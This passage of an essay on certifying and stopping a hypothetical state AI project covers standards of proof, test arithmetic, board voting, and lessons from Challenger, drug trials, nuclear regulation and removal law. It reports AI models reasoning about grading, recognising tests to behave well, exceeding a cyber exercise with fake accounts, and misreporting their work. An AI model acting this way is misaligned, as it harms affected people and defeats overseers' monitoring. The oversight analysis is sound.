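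OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-6 Astra was well aligned included a "honeypot", a hacking exercise with a tempting shortcut planted in the software that ran the test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, argues that the good result means little because the model often reasoned about how it would be graded. A few days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations. It now states in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

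The same doubt affects evidence of improvement. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

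Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training or a greater ability to recognize tests could explain the improvement. If the invented project's model passes its monitoring tests after the managers' fix, the certifier will face the same two explanations, and rerunning the tests will not show which is right. The certifier would need tests that look to the model like the project's ordinary work.

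### A developer that decided against itself

Developers sometimes act on evidence like this. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, 2026), describes two problems with the model. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also acted without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI gave up something valuable by scrapping the release, because the model was better than earlier ones at finishing long tasks without help.

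This is decent evidence that a developer can certify against its own product, but much weaker evidence that the managers of a state project would certify its end. OpenAI lost one release and published the system card for a successor seven weeks later. Losing GPT-6.1 Astra did not threaten anyone's job or program in the way that a termination trigger threatens a whole project.

The company also had an easy comparison to make. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Level scores are harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign of lost ground, though it could look reassuring, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve.

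### How likely must the danger be?

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the certifier may find that the project has met the trigger. Decision theory offers a simple way to set it. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *C* the cost of stopping a safe project, and *L* the loss from letting a dangerous one continue. Stopping is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Continuing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*. Stopping is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which works out as:

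*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The right limit depends only on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless stop. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, the certifier should end the project whenever the probability is above 1%. By setting that limit, the legislature in the invented example has accepted that ratio, perhaps without noticing. If it thought a miss was only 20 times as bad, the limit would be 4.8%, and the project could continue even if the safety team's 3% estimate was right. If it thought a miss was 1,000 times as bad, the limit would be 0.1%, and the project would have to end even if the managers' estimate was right.

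The same formula explains why criminal courts require much stronger proof. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Lawyers who join a certifying board may mistakenly apply that standard there out of habit.

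Stopping does not prevent the loss if a rival then builds an equally dangerous model. If there is a 50% chance of that, stopping now saves only half of *L* on average, and the limit rises from 1% to about 2%, which is still below the safety team's estimate. At a 90% chance, the limit rises to about 9%, and the project continues on either estimate. The legislature should allow for this when it sets the limit, rather than leave it to the certifier.

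A halt can be justified at a much lower probability of danger than termination. If a 60-day halt costs a twentieth as much as ending the project, and the inquiry would be sure to reveal a real danger, the limit for a halt is about 0.05%. The managers' estimate of 0.2% is four times that, so both sides in the example should accept a halt, whatever they think about termination.

The formula does not determine the values of *C* and *L*. Someone who thinks the loss would be human extinction can make *L* so large that any doubt is enough to stop the project, and someone who expects a permanent defeat by China can make *C* nearly as large. But a legislature required to write down a ratio must at least argue about it in public, before it knows which project the ratio will affect.

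### What a single test can settle

The certifier also has to turn test results into a probability. The figures below are invented. Suppose that 5% of models like this one are dangerous, and that 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones fail a test. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 40 of those fail, along with 95 of the 950 safe ones. Of the 135 models that fail, 40 are dangerous, so a model that fails has about a 30% chance of being dangerous.

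A model that fails the test has a 30% chance of being dangerous. People often guess closer to 80%, because they forget how many models were safe to begin with. The managers would be right to say that the alarm is probably false, but under a 1% limit, a 30% chance is far more than enough to end the project. Even a model that passes would have a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, since ten of the 865 models that pass are dangerous. A certifier that started from a 5% chance of danger would have to end the project whatever the result, so it would learn nothing useful from the test.

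The test is far more useful for the dispute in the example. The table starts from each side's estimate and shows what that estimate should become after a test result. In the second pair of rows, the model recognizes half of the tests that would have caught it and behaves well during them, so the test catches only 40% of dangerous models.

| Test and starting estimate | After a pass | After a failure |
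|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%: safety team, 3% | 0.7% | 20% |
| Catches 80%: managers, 0.2% | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| Catches 40%: safety team, 3% | 2.0% | 11% |
| Catches 40%: managers, 0.2% | 0.13% | 0.8% |

With the better test, a pass brings both sides' estimates below 1% and a failure raises both above it. The estimates still differ by a factor of more than 12, but the two sides agree on what the law requires. With the weaker test, the safety team's estimate stays above 1% and the managers' stays below it, whatever the result. A model that recognizes tests can therefore prevent the certifier from settling a dispute that could have been settled if the model were honest.

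The managers and the safety team have to agree on how accurate the test is, and they should do so before they see the result. Afterward, whichever side dislikes the result would have a reason to call the test unreliable. The certifier could measure the test's accuracy by training some small models to misbehave on purpose and counting how many the test catches. This would probably overstate the test's accuracy, because deliberate faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

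### How many votes should stop the project?

If a board is the certifier, its voting rule affects the standard of proof as much as any wording in the law. Suppose five members judge the evidence independently. Each detects a real danger 70% of the time and raises a false alarm 20% of the time when there is no danger. These rates are invented.

| Votes needed to stop | Votes needed to proceed | Dangerous projects stopped | Safe projects stopped |
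|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 97% | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 84% | 6% |
| 4 | 2 | 53% | 0.7% |

If one vote is enough to stop a project, a dangerous one continues only when all five members miss the danger, which happens 0.3<sup>5</sup> of the time, or about 0.2%. A safe one continues only when none of the five raises a false alarm, which happens 0.8<sup>5</sup> of the time, or about a third. If stopping requires four votes, safe projects are almost never stopped, but almost half of the dangerous ones continue.

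On a five-member board, the supermajority that Hastings-Woodhouse wants could correspond to the second row of the table. She warns that when tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken may tempt the people running a project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. A supermajority offers some protection against this, because an unsure member who abstains makes it harder for the project to proceed. But under that rule the board would also stop a quarter of safe projects. That error rate might be acceptable for a halt, or for refusing one training run until the managers bring a better safety case, but it is very high for ending a national program.

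The best rule depends on which starting estimate of the danger is right. Suppose exactly two of the five members vote to stop. That is mild evidence that the model is safe, because a dangerous model would get 3.5 such votes on average and a safe one would get one. The safety team's estimate falls from 3% to 2%, which is still high enough to end the project, while the managers' falls from 0.2% to 0.13%, which is too low. With a third vote to stop, even the managers' estimate would be high enough, at 1.2%. So a legislature that trusted the safety team should let two votes end the project, and one that trusted the managers should require three.

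All these figures assume that the members make independent mistakes. Real members' mistakes would be correlated, because they would read the same logs, rely on the same tests and perhaps have trained at the same few laboratories. If they always agreed, five members would be no better than one, and every row of the table would show 70% and 20%.

The truth is probably less extreme. Suppose that one dangerous model in five behaves so well in tests that its logs look clean to the whole board, while each member's overall detection rate stays at 70%. Under the two-vote rule, the board now stops 85% of dangerous projects rather than the 97% in the table, so it misses about five times as many. Adding more members of the same kind would help little with these models. It would help more to have one member's staff read the logs, another's run new tests, and a third's study the model's internal workings.

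Members can also lose their independence by talking to each other. If the most senior scientist speaks first, the others may decide their doubts are mistaken. The board could avoid this by having each member write down a probability before the discussion and keeping those first figures in the secret annex.

Voting rules can also change how people vote. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that jurors who think strategically may convict more innocent people when the verdict must be unanimous. Something similar could happen under the two-vote rule. A member's vote to stop changes the outcome only if exactly one colleague also votes to stop and the other three see no danger. A member who started from the managers' 0.2% might reason that those three are probably right, and vote to proceed despite having seen a warning sign. If enough members reasoned this way,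 the board would miss more dangers than the table suggests.

### Boards that stop clinical trials

Medicine has decades of experience stopping experiments while the evidence is still uncertain. In many large drug trials, patients and their doctors don't know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. A data and safety monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group as they come in and can recommend that the trial stop.

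These boards have to guard against checking the data too often. A researcher who checks once for a difference between two identical treatments, using the usual 5% threshold, will wrongly find one 5% of the time. If the researcher checks five times as the data accumulate and stops at the first apparent difference, the error rate rises to about 14%. Trial planners therefore set stopping boundaries before the trial begins. Under one common method, the first look can stop the trial only if chance would produce the result about five times in a million. The threshold then loosens to roughly the usual 5% by the last look. Planners often set a looser boundary for harm than for benefit, because they would rather stop early by mistake than keep giving patients a dangerous drug.

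The boundaries are guidelines, and a board may weigh other evidence, such as an unexpected side effect. The board can only make a recommendation, which the trial's sponsor may refuse, but sponsors seldom want to explain a refusal to regulators, or later to a court.

Pfizer's drug torcetrapib shows how much force a monitoring board's recommendation can have. The company had spent about $800 million on the drug, which raised "good" cholesterol, and its chief executive praised it to investors at the end of November 2006. Days later, the monitoring board of a trial with about 15,000 patients reported 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group, a difference that crossed a boundary set in advance. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug that weekend.

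A state AI project lacks some of the conditions that made this work. The board could count deaths in two large groups, whereas a certifier may have one model and no comparison group. Pfizer also faced a regulator that could have refused to approve the drug. If the sponsor is the government, it may face no consequences for refusing to stop, especially when the recommendation is secret.

The lesson about repeated testing applies better here. If the certifier runs the 80% test every quarter and a single failure ends the project, a safe model has a 34% chance of failing at least once within a year. If the managers may instead retake the test until the model passes, a dangerous model has a 59% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The law therefore has to fix in advance the number of tests and which result counts.

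In the invented example, the certifier could set its boundaries where the two sides would come to agree. Suppose it has only the weaker test, which catches 40% of dangerous models. Three passes in a row would lower the safety team's estimate to 0.9%, so training could begin. Two failures in a row would raise the managers' estimate to 3.1%, so the project would end. Mixed results would extend the halt, up to a final date. This works only if each test has an independent chance of catching a dangerous model. A model that recognized the first test would probably recognize the next two, so three passes would be little better evidence of safety than one.

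### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected an unusually cold night in Florida, and the engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. No earlier shuttle had launched with O-rings colder than 53°F, and the company recommended waiting until Challenger's were at least that warm.

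NASA's managers attacked the recommendation during a teleconference. One said he was appalled by it, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then withdrew the recommendation, although their engineers still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

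Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, told the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster that the usual roles were reversed the night before the launch. In earlier reviews, engineers had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but that night they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe".

They could not do that with the charts they had. O-rings had been damaged on the coldest flight, but also on one at 75°F, so NASA's managers could argue that temperature made no difference. The commission later added the flights without damage, which the engineers had left out. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven flights with damage included all four of the coldest.

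Even that would not have been proof beyond a shadow of a doubt, but NASA did not need such proof. If losing the shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as a day's delay, NASA should have waited a day if launching sooner added more than a 0.1% risk of that loss. The engineers' charts, though incomplete, met that standard.

In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, and that their culture expected engineers to back a warning with numbers. She disputes the popular view that the managers knowingly broke the rules, and on her account more honest managers might have made the same decision. That strengthens the case for settling the standard of proof beforehand, because people who think they are being rigorous can raise it without noticing.

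The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a dispute much like the one in the invented example. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate. But this is a single program that people study because it ended in disaster. Engineers' warnings that turn out to be wrong don't lead to presidential inquiries, so the case cannot show that safety teams are usually right.

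In the example, a meeting like NASA's would ask the safety team to prove its 3% estimate. The team could not, so training would begin. But under the law's 1% limit, a certifier would have to end the project even if it thought the managers were twice as likely to be right as the safety team.

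## Protecting the certifier from capture and its finding from override

A certifier who applies a 1% limit honestly will sometimes have to end a project that the head of government badly wants. The government can avoid that result by capturing the certifier, which means making sure in advance that the certifier serves the project or the politicians who control it. It can also wait for the finding and then override it. A government that has no lawful way to override a finding has more reason to capture the certifier.

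### How a certifier loses its independence

Capture usually happens without a bribe or a threat. Testers who borrow the project's computers, eat lunch with its engineers and hope to work there one day may come to share the managers' view of the risk without noticing. Outsiders can often see the conditions that make this likely, even though they can't see it happen.

| Route | How it works | Visible sign |
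|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The government picks people who already favor the project | A nominee drops out after officials object to a former employer |
| Removal | Members fear that an unwelcome finding will cost them their jobs | Members leave early, without a stated reason |
| Budget | Officials cut the certifier's money, or promise more | Funding changes soon after a finding |
| Shared staff | Testers move back and forth between the certifier and the project | The same names appear on both staff lists |
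| Reporting line | An official who wants the project to succeed sees findings first | Findings come out late or not at all |
| Dependence for data | The project chooses which models and logs the certifier sees | Tests cover only what the managers offered |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A director may resign because of illness, and a report may be late because the work was hard. Several signs at once are more worrying, and in 2026 the US government's AI testing center showed at least three.

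### The government's AI testing center

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. CAISSI mostly tests private companies' models and cannot stop any of them, so it is not a certifier. But an American state AI project would probably want CAISSI's testers, and a president could weaken a real certifier by the same means.

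In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center. He lasted four days, according to Khanna (2026), a letter to the commerce secretary from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The department said only that it changed its mind while he was still completing the hiring process, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*. The department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, though it is reasonable to worry that a tester might favor a former employer.

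His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The director of the center's parent institute has also run the center since then, and in November it still had no permanent head.

The center also stopped publishing its test findings. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to stop. In a letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked them to let publication continue "to the extent possible". The letter also describes an executive order from earlier that month, which set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and let the director of the NSA decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

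In July the center and its British counterpart did publish a preliminary assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. The center also has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. But that risk doesn't explain why the center stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, as Khanna says it did.

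In October the reporting line changed too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that three of the center's senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. In November two former government officials said that the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). An informal arrangement is harder to police than an official one because there may be no record of who asked for a change to a finding.

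Kratsios also helps lead the Genesis Mission, the government's AI program for science. If the center tested that program's models, its officials would answer to someone partly responsible for the program's success.

A White House official defended the move by arguing that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the center's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Others told ABC News that the change could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. These advantages matter because a poorly funded and isolated tester may find a danger that nobody acts on.

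But these arguments support an adviser better than a certifier. The White House could read every finding the day the center completed it without supervising the people who wrote it. Nobody has shown that officials changed a finding, and the former officials spoke anonymously, so the evidence indicates that the center has become easy to influence, not that anyone has captured it.

The center also depends on the companies it tests. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A company that disliked its results could presumably refuse to renew its agreement. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, even a much larger budget might not give the center the authority it needs, because no statute sets out its responsibilities. In June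 a House committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A president would then at least have to ask Congress before closing the center.

### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission a conflict of interest by requiring it both to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and to decide whether those plants were safe.

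In June 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's outside advisers on reactor safety reported that they had too little evidence to be sure that the Fermi reactor, planned near Detroit, would not endanger the public. The commission declined to publish their report and issued a construction permit two months later. Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent by law and requiring it to review license applications in public reports. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident does not prove that the advisers were right to object, because they had not predicted that fault, but the commission would have been wrong to keep their report secret even if the reactor had run perfectly.

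The commission's regulators also depended on its reactor developers for safety research, which was a less obvious problem. The head of reactor development, Milton Shaw, put more effort into a new type of reactor than into the regulators' questions about the ordinary plants that companies were building. When critics asked in the early 1970s whether emergency cooling would work, the regulators had few good experiments to cite.

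Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a separate agency took over reactor development and nuclear weapons. The act gave the regulators their own research office, so they no longer had to ask the developers for experiments.

Most of the new regulator's staff came from the old commission, and many kept their old habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found evidence that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still affected the regulator's work. An AI law could avoid some of this influence by creating the certifier before the project hires anyone. Otherwise the only experienced testers will be people who learned the job from the project's managers. Barring the certifier's staff from joining the project for a few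 years after they leave would also help, though it would deter some good candidates.

When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it did not give the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission authority over the nuclear weapons plants. The agency that ran those plants still regulated itself. A state AI project would do the same unless a separate body regulated it.

### Who may fire the certifier

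For most of the last century, American law gave members of independent boards strong protection against removal. In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy differences. The FTC's founding statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The Court had ruled in 1926 that a president could fire a postmaster at will, but it considered the FTC's work closer to that of a legislature or a court. Congress later gave similar protection to members of dozens of boards.

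In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that he could fire them. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to the president, who can fire them at any time. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

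Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling would upset many agencies Congress had created to base decisions on nonpartisan expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Gillian Metzger, a Columbia University law professor, told the newspaper that the opinion's language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. If she is right, the certifier's staff would be as exposed to presidential control as its members.

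On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. By five votes to four, it let a governor, Lisa Cook, stay in office while she challenged her removal, and it ruled that a president must give governors notice and a hearing before removing them. The inspectors general whom Trump fired in 2025 got no such protection. The majority relied on the precedent of the first national banks, which Congress had kept largely free of presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other officials who want this protection may need a similar precedent from the founding era.

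One precedent closely resembles a certifier. A 1792 law told the chief justice and several senior officials to inspect the new Mint's gold and silver coins every year. If the coins fell short of the standard by more than one part in 144, the inspectors had to certify that to the president, and the officers responsible were automatically disqualified from their posts. But the majority in *Slaughter* decided that the president could remove even this board's members at will, which meant that a president could remove the chief justice from the coin inspection, though not from the Supreme Court.

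Members of a new certifier might still be protected from dismissal if it only investigated. The Supreme Court distinguished executive power from work "of an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress to legislate. According to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion may leave agencies of the legislative branch outside the president's control. A congressional AI inspectorate might therefore be able to report on the project without fear of dismissal, but under *Bowsher v. Synar* its findings could not be binding.

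In the United States, Congress can probably make a certifier's finding binding or protect its members from dismissal, but not both. Supporters of a binding certifier could argue that it would judge only the government's own project, whereas the FTC regulates private companies. That argument is weak because the budget cuts in *Bowsher* also concerned the government's own programs.

### Protection that does not depend on tenure

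Congress can still make firing the certifier less useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists tools that the ruling appears to leave in place. Congress can require the Senate's consent to each board member, a quorum before the board acts, a supermajority for its decisions, and fixed procedures.

How well these tools work depends on whether the project continues or stops by default. Suppose a board has five seats, two of its members think the model is dangerous, and the president fires both. If stopping the project takes four votes, the firings guarantee that the board cannot stop it. But if continuing takes four votes, the three remaining members cannot approve the project, and the president must get the Senate to confirm a replacement. The law would have to specify four votes, because the remaining three could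 approve the project by themselves if it required four-fifths of the members present.

A board is also safer than a single official, because the general law on temporary appointments lets a president fill an inspector general's post with an acting official but doesn't cover seats on a board that governs an independent agency. A president might still fill a board seat without confirmation during a Senate recess. The arrangement also lets a hostile Senate end a safe project by confirming nobody, as it could with Hastings-Woodhouse's board.

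The law could also require a fired member's notes and draft findings to go straight to the congressional intelligence committees, so that firing a member to suppress a finding would send it to Congress. This would cost almost nothing and would not limit the president's power to fire anyone.

Federal judges have the strongest protection, because only impeachment can remove them. Congress could require the project to get a judge's approval before each training run, much as intelligence agencies need a court's approval for some surveillance. The judge would rely on the board's evidence but could not be fired for accepting it. But judges know little about AI, and the Supreme Court might decide that approving training runs is outside the courts' power.

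### Five rules for override

An honest finding may not stop a project if the government can ignore it. The table compares five rules for what happens after a certifier finds that a project has met its trigger.

| Rule | Who takes the blame for continuing | How soon the project can continue | How a government can evade the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Often nobody, if the advice is secret | At once | Ignore the advice, or never ask for it |
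| Signed public reasons | The leader who signs | Within a day | Give a vague reason, such as national security |
| Override that lapses unless the legislature renews it | The leader, then the legislators who vote for it | Within a day, but only for a fixed period | Finish the model before the period ends, or deny that the law applies |
| Agreement of two separate authorities | Both, though each may point to the other | Days or weeks | Choose a second authority that depends on the first |
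| Binding finding | Nobody, unless the legislature changes the law | Only after a new law | Capture the certifier, or redefine the project |

Under the binding rule, the certifier takes the blame if it stops a project that was safe after all. That could make its members timid, especially if they can be fired. A certifier that only advises has less to fear, but the energy secretary's long dispute with the nuclear weapons safety board shows how easily a department can disregard advice it doesn't want.

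Britain already uses something like signed reasons. A ministry's most senior civil servant must object to spending that is improper or poor value, and can then proceed only if the minister gives a written order. In 1991 Tim Lankester, who ran the British aid ministry, objected to paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia because his economists thought it a bad use of £234 million. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered him to pay. The public learned of the objection from an auditors' report in 1993, and the High Court ruled the payments unlawful in 1994. The written order showed who was responsible, but three years is far too slow for an AI model that might take months to train. An AI law would need to require publication on the day the leader signs.

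The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that its limited role did not amount to "hostilities". Lawyers for an AI project could similarly decide that its engineers were no longer "training" a model but only "evaluating" it. Congress could make that harder by cutting off money for the project's computers when the override lapses, because federal officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided can face criminal charges.

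Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept someone's messages also needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. In an emergency, interception can start on the minister's signature alone, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. The prime minister generally cannot dismiss a commissioner unless both houses of Parliament agree. Commissioners refuse very few warrants, which could mean that they defer to ministers or that ministers no longer send them weak applications.

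This rule would be hard to copy in Washington. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire any executive official who refused to give the second signature, so the second authority would have to be a court or Congress itself.

A legislature can override even a binding rule. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a federal agency from completing the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would destroy the habitat of an endangered fish, the snail darter. Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions. The committee voted unanimously against exempting the dam, partly because finishing it would cost more than it was worth. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam anyway, in a clause of a spending bill, and the agency filled the reservoir. The managers of a popular AI project could seek a similar clause. A founding law can't forbid that, but it could require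 a separate vote on any later exemption, and Congress would at least have to set that requirement aside openly.

Rules can't physically stop a leader from carrying on, as President Bush briefly did in 2004 when he renewed a surveillance program without the Justice Department's signature. Leaders may also want to stop a project that the certifier has found safe, as when President Trump refused in 2017 to certify a nuclear deal that inspectors said Iran was keeping. Stopping a project without a finding needs fewer safeguards if the leader only halts it, because a successor can reverse a halt. Ending the project should require an act of the legislature.

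### Who should have the last word?

Elected leaders have a strong claim to the final say on national security. A certifier sees one project, while a president also sees intelligence about the rival's project, the state of the armed forces and the risk of war. If a board of scientists ends the project and the country then loses a war, voters cannot remove the scientists. The majority in *Slaughter* made this argument about government in general, saying that when officials use power badly, the people should "know whom to blame—and whom to fire".

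Elected leaders may bind themselves in advance to a certifier's finding. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer toward the Sirens once he hears them. Economists defend independent central banks in a similar way. A government that controls interest rates will be tempted to cut them before an election and let prices rise afterwards, so it does better to give up that control beforehand. The temptation to continue a dangerous AI project is just as predictable, because the benefits of winning a race are immediate and the danger is uncertain.

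But Odysseus bound only himself, whereas a legislature also binds its successors and the people who elect them. He also knew what the Sirens would do, while legislators who write a trigger today cannot know how close a rival will be in five years. A leader who does know may have good reasons to break the rule.

These objections would be decisive if a founding law were permanent, but a later legislature can repeal it, as Congress did for the Tellico Dam. Elected leaders can therefore still overrule a binding finding, though no single leader can do so alone and overnight. The argument from blame is also weak for a secret project, so anyone who relies on it should reject the advice-only rule and insist at least on signed public reasons.

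A lapsing override seems the best compromise for the United States. It lets the president respond quickly to a real emergency, requires Congress to share the decision, and relies less on a certifier whom the president can fire. A president who can openly override a finding should also be less tempted to corrupt it.

### Two rules applied to the invented project

Suppose that on day 60 the certifier finds a 2% chance that the next model will escape human control. The law's limit is 1%. Training will take 90 days, and the president believes that the rival state will have a similar model within six months.

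Under the rule of signed public reasons, the president signs a statement on day 61 accepting the 2% risk because of the rival. Training starts that day and finishes on day 150. Legislators who object have to pass a new law, which the president can veto, and the next election may be two years away. The president can also sign again for the next model. If five models each carry a 2% risk, their combined risk is nearly 10%, which nobody would have approved as a single decision.

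Under the lapsing rule, the president signs the same statement, but it expires after 30 days unless both chambers approve it. If either chamber rejects it or fails to vote, the project ends on day 90, when training is a third complete. The managers can anticipate this, so they rent three times as many computers to try to finish the model by day 90, and it may already exist when the legislature votes.

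The legislature could close that gap by letting the president's signature preserve the project but not start the training run. The staff would keep their jobs and the computers would stay ready, but training would wait for the vote. The country would lose up to 30 days in its race with the rival.
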